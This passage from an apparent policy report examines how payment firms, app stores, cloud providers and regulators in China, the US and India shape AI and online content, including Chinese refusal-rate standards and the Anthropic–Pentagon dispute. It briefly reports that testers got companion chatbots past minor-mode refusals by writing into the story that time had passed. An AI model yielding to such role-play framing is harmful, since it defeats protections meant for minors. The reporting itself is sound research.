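Payment firms' demands also affected video games in July 2025. On 11 July Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, urged Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop serving game stores that sold games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse, and said there were hundreds of such games. According to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*, the group based that number on tags written by players, and the organisations that signed the letter didn't answer when asked whether they had checked it.

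Four days later Steam, the dominant store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and told developers to comply with payment firms' standards, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Steam removed hundreds of games. On 24 July itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, hid many adult games from its listings without notice while it reviewed them. GosuGamers reported that the store's owner said the games were still on the site, and that creators would have to confirm that their work met the rules of their payment processors.

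The removals affected games that had little to do with the complaint. According to Engadget's *VILE*, Steam blocked the horror game *VILE: Exhumed* although it contained nothing objectionable. Engadget also reported that the payment firms had not published the exact rules, so developers couldn't check their games against them. Nobody had to show that any of the games was illegal. The firms apparently wanted to protect their reputations, a motive the formula *qpF* > *m* leaves out, and they bore almost none of the developers' losses.

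### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025, three months after Civitai lost its card payments, state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple and Google. NAAG's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025), an announcement by their national association, gives the number of signatories as 47. They asked how each payment firm found and removed sellers of deepfake pornography and the tools for making it.

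The attorneys general targeted deepfake tools, a much narrower category than adult content. But they wanted payment firms to search for the sellers instead of waiting for complaints, as Missoula Current reported. Payment Expert (2025) notes that they pointed to websites that displayed card and wallet logos beside the tools. A payment firm can find such websites by searching the web for its own logo. Finding a seller who has registered as a photo studio is much harder, because the payment records look ordinary.

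The attorneys general had a precedent from 2020, when Visa and Mastercard said they would stop processing payments on Pornhub because of videos showing sexual assault. But the letter was a request, and officials disagreed publicly about how much of a threat it carried. The California Attorney General called it a way to open communication with the companies. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) warned of "potential legal consequences". Five of the six companies didn't immediately comment, according to Payments Dive. California soon made the threat more concrete with Assembly Bill 621, which also covers payment processors.

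### Why nobody can recall a copied model

A downloaded model is a file that runs without contacting the host that supplied it, so neither the host nor a payment firm can switch it off. If a typical LoRA takes up 200 megabytes, the 5,000 models that users moved to Hugging Face fit on a one-terabyte drive. Anyone who keeps a copy can upload them all again after the next removal.

Hosts could make this harder by comparing new uploads with the digital fingerprints of files they have already removed. Wang and colleagues propose that hosts share these fingerprints. They traced the archive's copies on Hugging Face to 942 collections uploaded by only 424 accounts, and two of the collections held the same 9,982 files. Most of the collections had no description or an empty one, which helped them go unnoticed, because Hugging Face relies heavily on users' reports. A simple fingerprint check would catch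 exact copies but miss any file altered even slightly.

Removing models of particular people also does little for victims who aren't famous. In Cui and colleagues' data, 55.8% of the 24,105 sexual fakes showed people who were not celebrities, though this share is approximate because their software for recognising celebrities was right only 88% of the time. Users no longer need a model trained on a classmate to make a fake of her, because a general model can undress a person in a single photograph or turn the photograph into a video. Hosts can't delete the general models without taking them away from everyone else.

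### What cutting off access and money still does

Many people who would like to make fake nudes don't have the skill or equipment to run a model themselves. Civitai made it easy for them by showing sample pictures beside each model and letting them generate images on the site. Hugging Face has no such gallery, and users quoted by Gorwa and Veale complained that they couldn't see what its models produced. After Civitai's ban, one 4chan user in Medeiros and colleagues' study wrote that people now had to make their own celebrity models, and that they couldn't find models of two women they wanted. Old copies survived, but new models had become less convenient to get.

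Asking others for help didn't work well either. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images on the 4chan board received a picture or a tool in reply. Their software misses some replies, so the true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher before most requests succeeded. Some people learned to make the images themselves, often with help from experienced users. The rest could turn to commercial nudify services, which need a way to take payment.

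People also advertise these services for financial reward. Two-thirds of the Reddit posts that mentioned a nudify app contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster credits when someone used it. In October 2025 the company behind the most-mentioned app gave itself the right to cancel these rewards, and mentions of the app fell sharply. Some users switched to other apps, but the drop suggests that much of the promotion came from people seeking credits. They may stop if a payment firm makes the credits worthless.

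Payment firms and hosts also have more power over models that companies run for their customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 rule-breaking models offered by two companies that run image models on their own machines for other developers. These companies can remove a model or add a filter, and customers have no copy unless they downloaded one elsewhere. If the companies refuse, a card network can threaten their income. This threat is weaker against a service that accepts cryptocurrency, but a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate is much more likely to have a bank card than a cryptocurrency wallet.

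## How does China use intermediaries to control AI?

In China the government tells app stores what to check before they list an AI app, whereas in the United States Apple and Google largely decide this for themselves. Chinese app stores must first check whether the model behind the app is on a register kept by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC reported in a notice of November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, that 1,245 AI services had completed the filing for this register by 31 October, and that local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that run on those services' models. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

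The shorter registration spares small developers a lot of work, but it also turns model companies into intermediaries. An app built on a filed model inherits whatever refusals the model company has trained into the model, and the company can cut off an app that causes trouble.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

The basic rules are in *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or university keeps for its own use. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans material that incites people to subvert the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, and the same sentence bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.

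A new public chatbot normally goes through these steps:

1. The developer assesses the model's security, either itself or through an outside firm.
2. It sends the results, with details of its training data and filters, to the provincial office of the CAC, which checks them and passes them to the national office.
3. It files its algorithm separately. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide, limit this duty to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, but officials read that category broadly.
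4. The CAC adds the service to the register with a filing number. The provider must show the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page.
5. An app store checks the paperwork before it lists the app.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set pass marks for testing whether AI models comply with the country's content bans. Its *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, 2024) lists 31 kinds of risk, with the political ones first. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions and sample 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer must also write 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. From a sample of 300 questions in each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of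 the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025 and kept the same approach.

The limit on refusing permitted questions is unusual because a developer can fail the test by blocking too much, whereas the hosting company in Hamdani's example lost nothing by removing lawful photographs. The limit protects users only weakly, because the developer chooses the questions and nobody repeats the test each time a user is refused.

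A model that refused only 90% of forbidden questions would pass a test on a fair sample of 300 less than 1% of the time, so the test can expose a careless developer. But a model can pass without refusing every forbidden question, and one that refused exactly 95% would answer 50,000 out of a million.

### What distributors must check

China has spread the duties on distributors over several sets of rules:

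| Rules | In force | What distributors must do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | App stores check an app's security assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules |
| Generative-AI measures | August 2023 | App stores have no separate duty, but the CAC can have other organisations block foreign services that break the rules |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | App stores ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling; platforms look for labels on what users post |
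| Human-like AI measures | July 2026 | App stores check security assessments and filings before they list companion services |

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The CAC and two ministries issued provisions on it, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), before ChatGPT was widely used. These provisions gave app stores most of the power that the later rules rely on.

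*Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the China Internet Information Office (another English name for the CAC), requires a visible label on AI-generated material and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms must read the hidden label and tell users that the post is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader says they used AI, the platform marks the post as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected of being AI-generated. Providers and platforms must also preserve the labels, according to AGORA's summary of the rules, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

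The newest rules cover AI that imitates a person's personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user, such as a virtual boyfriend. App stores must verify these services' security assessments and filings, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The register makes a Chinese app store's job much easier, because the store can check a filing number against a public list in seconds. The store therefore acts as what Kraakman calls a bouncer. But the number shows only that some model passed a test on some date. An app can display a filed model's number and send its users' questions to a different model, and the store would have to test the app to notice.

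### Apple and the 2023 rules

Apple acted on the generative-AI measures before they took effect. On 1 August 2023 it removed more than a hundred apps offering services like ChatGPT from its Chinese store, according to Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*, which used data from the analytics firm Qimai. Apple told developers that deep synthesis services needed a licence to operate in China, JW Insights reported in *Multiple AIGC applications are removed from Apple App Store in China*.

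Many of the removed apps were probably small products that passed users' questions to a foreign model. But 9to5Mac (2023) reported that the removals also included Spark, a chatbot that the large Chinese company iFlytek had launched on 29 June, and ChatGAi Plus, then ninth among paid apps in the store. The CAC didn't clear the first chatbots for general release until the end of August, so on the day of the removals developers had no way to meet the new requirements. No official order is public. Apple may have received one, or it may have chosen to lose two weeks of sales rather than risk carrying an app that broke the rules.

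Apple now also needs its own product to be on the register. On 15 July 2026, the CAC's official news account, 网信中国, listed Apple Intelligence, the AI built into Apple's phones, among seven newly filed services that run on handsets (*关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). A store owner waiting for its own approval has a good reason to avoid antagonizing the regulator over other companies' apps.

### Closing the way out

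Registering domestic services achieves little if users can easily switch to foreign ones. China's network blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't offer it there. People get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), an app that sends a phone's traffic through a server in another country.

Apple told the US senators Ted Cruz and Patrick Leahy that it removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017. The Chinese government had begun requiring VPN providers to hold a licence, which those that bypassed the government's internet blocks were unlikely to get. Apple also removes other kinds of apps in China. According to its transparency report for 2022, it removed 1,474 apps at governments' request that year, 1,435 of them in China, where many were games without a licence.

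Russia later used the same method. In July 2024 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, had Apple remove about 25 VPN apps from the Russian store, according to the Interfax news agency. That September GreatFire, a censorship monitoring group, compared the Russian store with others and found 98 VPN apps missing. Some developers may have withdrawn their own apps, and some orders may be secret, so the difference doesn't prove that Apple went beyond its instructions. But it does show that an official count can leave out most of the apps missing from a store.

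Installed copies stay on people's phones, but VPN apps need frequent updates because the authorities keep finding and blocking their servers. A user who can't update may lose the connection within months.

### What the clean-up campaigns count

Every year the CAC runs campaigns in which local offices press platforms to remove particular kinds of material, rather than relying on checks at the point of entry. In June 2025 it reported that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 items of content and 3,700 accounts.

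A new campaign began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak filters and missing labels. In July, the CAC reported that officials and platforms had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, 6 million items and 26,000 accounts in that phase. Online shops took down over 1,300 rule-breaking AI products, hosts removed nine open datasets, and Huawei added a special check of filings and labels to its app store. The second phase concentrated on fake news, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. According to the CAC, by September it had led to the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, whose stores serve Android users in China, were also retesting a sample of the apps they already carried. The American stores have apparently had little success with such retesting.

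These figures measure enforcement activity. The number of products rose fourfold from the first phase in 2025 to the first phase in 2026, but officials may have worked harder, counted more kinds of product or faced a much larger market. The national total of 14,000 products is more than six times the 2,200 services and apps now on the register, but it includes "agents", chatbot characters that users design, and a single site can host thousands of them. Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, told a newspaper that Shanghai's office alone had taken down 14,000 agents. Either nearly all of the national total came from Shanghai or someone has mixed up the two figures.

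The published cases also give a one-sided picture. They include accounts that used AI to rewrite *Journey to the West* as lurid drama, fake disaster rescue scenes and put public figures' faces on dancers. None involves criticism of the Communist Party. People have probably used AI for that, so either the platforms stop it earlier or the CAC prefers not to publish those cases.

### Companion apps as a test

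The July 2026 rules on human-like AI are the best recent test of how firms respond, because journalists tried the apps just before and after the rules took effect. Like the 2023 measures, the rules ban content that endangers national security or incites separatism, and they also ban content that encourages suicide or makes users emotionally dependent, as 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send the authorities a security assessment.

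By 15 July, three of China's most popular chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qianwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, had withdrawn features that let people talk to characters, many of them created by users, according to the newspaper report *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026). Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI, told 冯 that the rules don't cover agents that look things up or write documents. But the platforms had so many user-made agents that they couldn't check which ones had drifted into companionship, so they closed them all to be safe. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, gave National Business Daily a similar explanation and added that nobody knows at what point a conversation becomes "emotional interaction".

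The smaller companion apps kept operating and complied less. Southern Metropolis Daily tested ten of them the day before the rules took effect. All ten had a mode for minors, but only two had any way to verify a user's age, and none fully prevented a user in that mode from forming an intimate relationship with a character. Some characters refused to be the tester's boyfriend, then agreed after the tester wrote into the story that time had passed and the two had fallen in love. After the rules took effect, 冯 found that one app, 喵呜小手机, still offered a sexualised character described as a 16-year-old girl. Another app, EchoMe, disappeared from the stores after officials in Hangzhou intervened in May and had not returned by late July.

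The model of an intermediary's choice predicts much of this. A free character earns a company like ByteDance almost nothing, while trouble with the regulator could endanger its whole business, so it refuses characters even when misuse is very unlikely. The owners of a companion app would lose their whole business by closing its characters, and they may reasonably hope that officials will act against other companies first.

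### Do companies obey?

Leaked records can show how often companies ignore government instructions, which official statements can't. In *The Limits of Commercialized Censorship in China*, the political scientist Blake Miller used internal documents from Sina Weibo, the country's main microblogging service, that recorded government directives and how censors responded. Weibo disobeyed 16% of the directives. Miller then searched databases of hundreds of millions of posts for the material that censors had handled and compared the censors' performance across events.

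He attributes the disobedience mainly to competition with Tencent, because Weibo worried that users would leave if it censored more strictly. Instructions also came from several government bodies, which made them harder to enforce. The evidence comes from one company in the early 2010s, before the CAC had its present powers, and the rate may well be lower now. Still, the 16% figure is useful because it comes from the company's own records. At the time, outsiders mostly assumed that gaps in censorship were either deliberate or a result of the government's limited capacity.

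A chatbot company has the same reason to hold back on filtering, since users dislike refusals and can easily switch to a competitor. The security standard weakens that motive by setting the same pass marks for every company, but can't remove it, because a company can loosen its filters a little after passing the test and see whether anyone notices.

Companies that obey also differ in what they censor. *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, 2017) extracted the lists of words banned from chat in more than 200 Chinese games. The lists contained over 180,000 different entries. The study found no sign that the government had issued a master list, which the games should then have largely shared, or that provincial offices had issued their own, in which case games from the same province should have had similar lists. Games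 were likely to have similar lists if the same company had developed or published them.

Crandall, Crete-Nishihata, Knockel and colleagues (2013) found even less agreement in an earlier study of two chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC. Together the programs blocked 4,256 terms, but only 138 of them (about 3%) were on both lists. Part of that gap may come from different spellings of the same idea, so the companies probably agreed more about topics than about words.

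The Chinese government holds companies responsible for the outcome and leaves them to guess the details. TC260 takes the same approach to AI, requiring each developer to compile its own keyword library of at least 10,000 terms. A phrase banned on one chatbot may therefore work on another, and users can find the gaps by comparing services.

### Why leaks may not matter much

Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that a government can control what most people know without stopping everyone from finding banned information. She distinguishes fear, which deters people from speaking by punishing them, from friction, which makes information slower or more expensive to get, and flooding, which buries it under other material. The Chinese authorities reserve fear mostly for prominent people, because punishing ordinary users draws attention to what they said. They rely on friction and flooding for everyone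 else. Someone who could reach a banned article with a VPN and 20 minutes of effort usually reads something else, often without realising that the government influenced the choice.

Chen and Yang (2019) tested part of this in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the blocks and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news, because demand for it was low. When Chen and Yang temporarily encouraged students to read it, for example with quizzes, many kept reading afterwards and changed some of their political views.

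Friction can also fail if it is imposed suddenly. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of September 2014, many users got a VPN to keep using it, as Hobbs and Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). The VPN also gave them access to Facebook and Twitter, and many joined. The government avoided this mistake with chatbots by steering ordinary users to domestic services before ChatGPT could become a habit.

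Roberts was writing about search results and news sites. Her argument may apply even better to chatbots, because they give one fluent answer instead of a page of links. A user who gets a bland paragraph about a protest may not notice that anything is missing. However, a chatbot that refuses to answer shows the user that the topic is restricted. Research on how Chinese users react to the two kinds of response would help settle this, but there is little of it.

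### What Chinese models refuse

Researchers can measure AI censorship more directly than most other censorship, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can put the same question to a company's official app and to a copy of its model running on their own computer. If only the app refuses, the company added the block in the app, and if both refuse, the company trained the refusal into the model.

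In January 2025 the magazine WIRED tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The official app sometimes began a detailed answer to a sensitive question, then deleted it and suggested talking about mathematics or coding. Copies running on an American cloud service and on a journalist's own machine didn't delete their answers, but on some subjects they gave short replies that followed the Chinese government's position.

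How often a model refuses depends heavily on the questions. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, wrote 1,360 prompts about subjects such as Taiwan's independence and the Cultural Revolution, and DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% of them (*1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, 2025). Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They still censored more than the American models when asked in English, where their training data should have been more varied, so a shortage of uncensored Chinese text can't be the whole explanation.

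Counting a model's refusals misses answers that omit information. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek's model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its answers with the reasoning it wrote before them. The reasoning often included material about government accountability or public protest that the answer left out, and a user who read only the answer would have no way to tell.

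Censorship in a model's weights also remains when the model is run abroad. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran copies of three DeepSeek models on its own servers in 2025 and found that they repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of a rival government and chose which narratives to test, but the academics Pan and Xu also found a large gap.

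Retraining the model can remove these refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 censored subjects. The Chinese rules cover public services, so they don't stop someone in Shanghai from running a downloaded copy of R1 1776 at home. Very few people will go to that trouble, which is consistent with Roberts's argument.

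### What nobody outside can count

The evidence is weakest for the official apps, where most Chinese users encounter AI. Outsiders can test these apps with a Chinese phone number, but the results depend on the account's history, and a company can change its filters without telling anyone. A refusal recorded in March may be gone by April, and researchers can't rerun the test on the old version, as they can with downloaded weights.

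Outsiders also cannot tell why an app refuses to answer. The law may require it, an official may have called, or a nervous employee may have added the subject to a blocklist after seeing a competitor punished. Weibo's leaked records distinguished government directives from the company's own decisions, so Miller could measure disobedience. Nobody has leaked comparable records from a chatbot company.

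The CAC lists the services that complete filing, but not the ones that fail, withdraw or never apply. A developer that drops a whole type of product, as ByteDance did with user-made characters, leaves a public record in its shutdown notice. There is no similar record of products that developers never build, or of political questions that users no longer ask chatbots because they expect a refusal or fear that someone will read them.

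## When do intermediaries refuse?

Weibo ignored about one Chinese government directive in six and told nobody. In countries with independent courts, companies can also refuse openly, and some do. Refusals take five main forms:

- *Lawsuit.* The company asks a court to cancel the demand, and may keep complying while it waits.
- *Public non-compliance.* The company announces that it won't do what officials want.
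- *Narrow reading.* The company obeys an order but interprets it as covering as little as possible.
- *Withdrawal.* The company stops offering the service in that country, so officials there have nothing left to regulate.
- *Quiet non-performance.* The company appears to comply but does less than officials asked, as Weibo did.

Outsiders rarely learn of quiet non-performance unless someone leaks it. The other four forms of refusal are easier to document, and one dispute in 2026 between the US military and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved three of them.

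### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government was a customer in this dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

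On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the military or its partners. He said he might instead force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

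On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and the company later estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

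The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that companies doing business with the US military could no longer conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This made the Pentagon's other suppliers intermediaries in what had been a dispute between a buyer and a seller, because Hegseth was ordering them to cut off Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sold Claude to their customers and also worked for the Pentagon, so the post, read literally, meant they would have to give up one or the other.

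### Three cloud companies read the order narrowly

The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March covered much less than Hegseth's post. It relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The law does not let him order contractors to drop the supplier from their other work.

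By 6 March all three cloud companies had adopted the narrower reading. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Claude could stay in its office software, GitHub and AI Foundry for every customer except the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Google and Amazon also said that Claude would remain available for work unrelated to defence, according to The Hill's *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Anthropic agreed, with Amodei saying that the notice applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, Fortune (2026) reported.

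A narrow reading suited the cloud companies because they could keep both Anthropic and the Pentagon by separating military customers from the rest, which a cloud provider can do through its accounts. It still carried some risk because, as Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out, the Pentagon could have quietly enforced Hegseth's post by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. The government later conceded in her court that no statute supported the wider ban.

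Microsoft also sided with Anthropic in court, asking in a brief dated 10 March for a temporary halt to the designation (Microsoft 2026). It complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time, so they would immediately have to search their products for Claude, rebuild some of them and perhaps renegotiate contracts. It added that officials had publicly used a related power only once before, against a foreign company, and that the government might still try to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

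Other companies were more cautious. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, worried about the consequences of being associated with it, and many defence contractors looked into ending their use of Claude. Law firms sent alerts suggesting that military contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Fortune reported that Lockheed Martin, a large weapons maker, expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single language model supplier. A company in that position has little reason to argue about what an order means.

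### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had based its designation on two laws. Challenges under § 3252 go to an ordinary federal court, while those under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In her view, § 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, and it had stopped relying on the memo's claim that Anthropic could access models after delivering them. It also conceded that Claude was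 no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the parallel designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority did not think a supply-chain risk required bad intent and focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

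The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair procedure, which Judge Lin had accepted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect after the D.C. decision. Both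 rulings leave the cloud companies free to sell Claude to customers outside the Pentagon's supply chain.

### X goes to court in India

X sued over an Indian system that relies on safe harbour, in which officials send takedown orders to intermediaries through an online portal called Sahyog. India's Ministry of Railways had ordered X to remove posts about a stampede at New Delhi railway station, according to Newslaundry's *HC dismisses X plea challenging govt portal over takedown orders* (2025).

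The orders were based on section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, under which an intermediary loses its protection from liability if it fails to remove unlawful material (Digital Policy Alert's *India*). X argued that the section gives officials no power to order removals, and that they had to follow the procedure in section 69A of the same act, which has more safeguards (LiveLaw's *Social Media Must Be Regulated* (2025)). If X had simply ignored the orders, it could have become liable for what its users posted.

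The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case on 24 September 2025, and X appealed. The court called Sahyog "an instrument of public good", according to The Leaflet's critical commentary, *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*. It also held that X, as an American company, could not claim the right to free speech in Article 19 of India's constitution, because that right belongs to citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the reasoning weak, partly because Article 14 of the constitution does protect foreign companies.

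X had obeyed most of the government's requests in the meantime. In its appeal, it said it had received 29,118 requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641, or 91.49%, according to the news report *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X gave the figures to rebut the judge's finding that it intended to defy Indian law. They are its own count, and they don't show whether the 2,477 requests it refused were more important than the others. But the high compliance rate suggests that X objected mainly to the procedure.

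### An advisory that lasted two weeks

India had tried to use the same kind of pressure on AI. On 1 March 2024, its IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to people in India. A platform that ignored the advisory risked losing its safe harbour, even though the advisory was not a new law.

Start-up founders and investors objected publicly because a permission requirement could have delayed every new product. A minister soon said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked platforms to label unreliable models. The companies got most of what they wanted without going to court or having to decide whether to obey.

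### Google leaves mainland China

Google opened a search site for mainland China in 2006 and, as a condition of operating there, removed results that the authorities prohibited. In January 2010 it reported that hackers in China had attacked its systems and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. It announced that it would stop censoring its results and that this might mean closing the site.

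Google had no realistic prospect of persuading a Chinese court to overrule the censors. In March 2010 it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. This ended Google's own part in the censorship, but China's network filters still blocked many sensitive searches, and Baidu, already China's leading search engine, gained users.

Analysts estimated Google's annual revenue in China at hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with nearly $24 billion worldwide in 2009. The larger loss was future growth in the country that already had the most internet users.

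### What the companies had to lose

| Company | Form of refusal | What obeying would cost | What refusing could cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Public non-compliance, then lawsuits | Its limits on two uses of Claude | Pentagon contracts and billions in other revenue | One court for it, one against |
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon, 2026 | Narrow reading | All sales of Claude | Pentagon business | Government conceded the wider ban had no legal basis |
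| X, 2025 | Lawsuit | Little for each post | Its safe harbour | Lost, then appealed |
| Google, 2010 | Withdrawal | Continued censorship of its main product | A small share of revenue, and future growth | Left; the censorship continued |

These companies chose to become public examples, so they are not a representative sample. Most refusals and decisions to comply attract no attention. Four factors still come up repeatedly.

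Intermediaries sometimes refuse when a demand threatens their core business. Anthropic told the court that giving up its remaining limits would contradict its founding purpose. Google's main product was search, and Chinese censors decided what it could show. In India, X's core business is at stake only when thousands of removals are counted together, because X, like Hamdani's hosting company, loses almost nothing by deleting a single post. This may be why X challenged the portal as a whole while obeying most of the requests that came through it.

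Google could afford to leave China in 2010. Apple sells far more there and also makes many of its phones in the country, and it has removed VPN and chatbot apps from its Chinese store. The two American companies have similar lawyers and similar public commitments to free expression, but they responded differently to the same government, probably in large part because Apple had more money at stake.

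*Independent courts.* Courts seem to affect how companies refuse more than whether they do. Google had no court to turn to when it refused, so it had to leave. In the United States and India, companies could sue and stay. The possibility of a lawsuit also makes it safer for a company to read a statute narrowly, if it expects a judge to read the statute carefully. Officials sometimes back down with no court involved, as they did with the Indian advisory.

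*Public support.* According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of competitors OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Public support may leave a company less isolated when it refuses, but it did not win the case. A lack of support may matter more. No payment company is known to have gone to court to keep serving Civitai or the makers of adult games, and a firm that did would have had to defend pornography in public for the sake of a small fee.

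These factors don't explain Microsoft's court brief well. Microsoft describes itself as a major government contractor, and its narrow reading already let it keep selling Claude to everyone else, so it had a financial reason to say nothing more. But the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft publicly opposed its government customer and stated that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance within the United States.

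Part of the explanation is that Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the Pentagon, so the designation imposed costs on it even if read narrowly. Microsoft also feared that the government would use supply-chain powers in other contract disputes, and that it might be the next target. But its competitors had similar reasons and did less, so the judgement of the people in charge probably explains some of the difference. Microsoft also wrote a careful brief, in which it asked only for a pause, argued that an immediate change could hamper American troops, and said that the government and Anthropic agreed about most things.

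### Does refusal give companies a veto?

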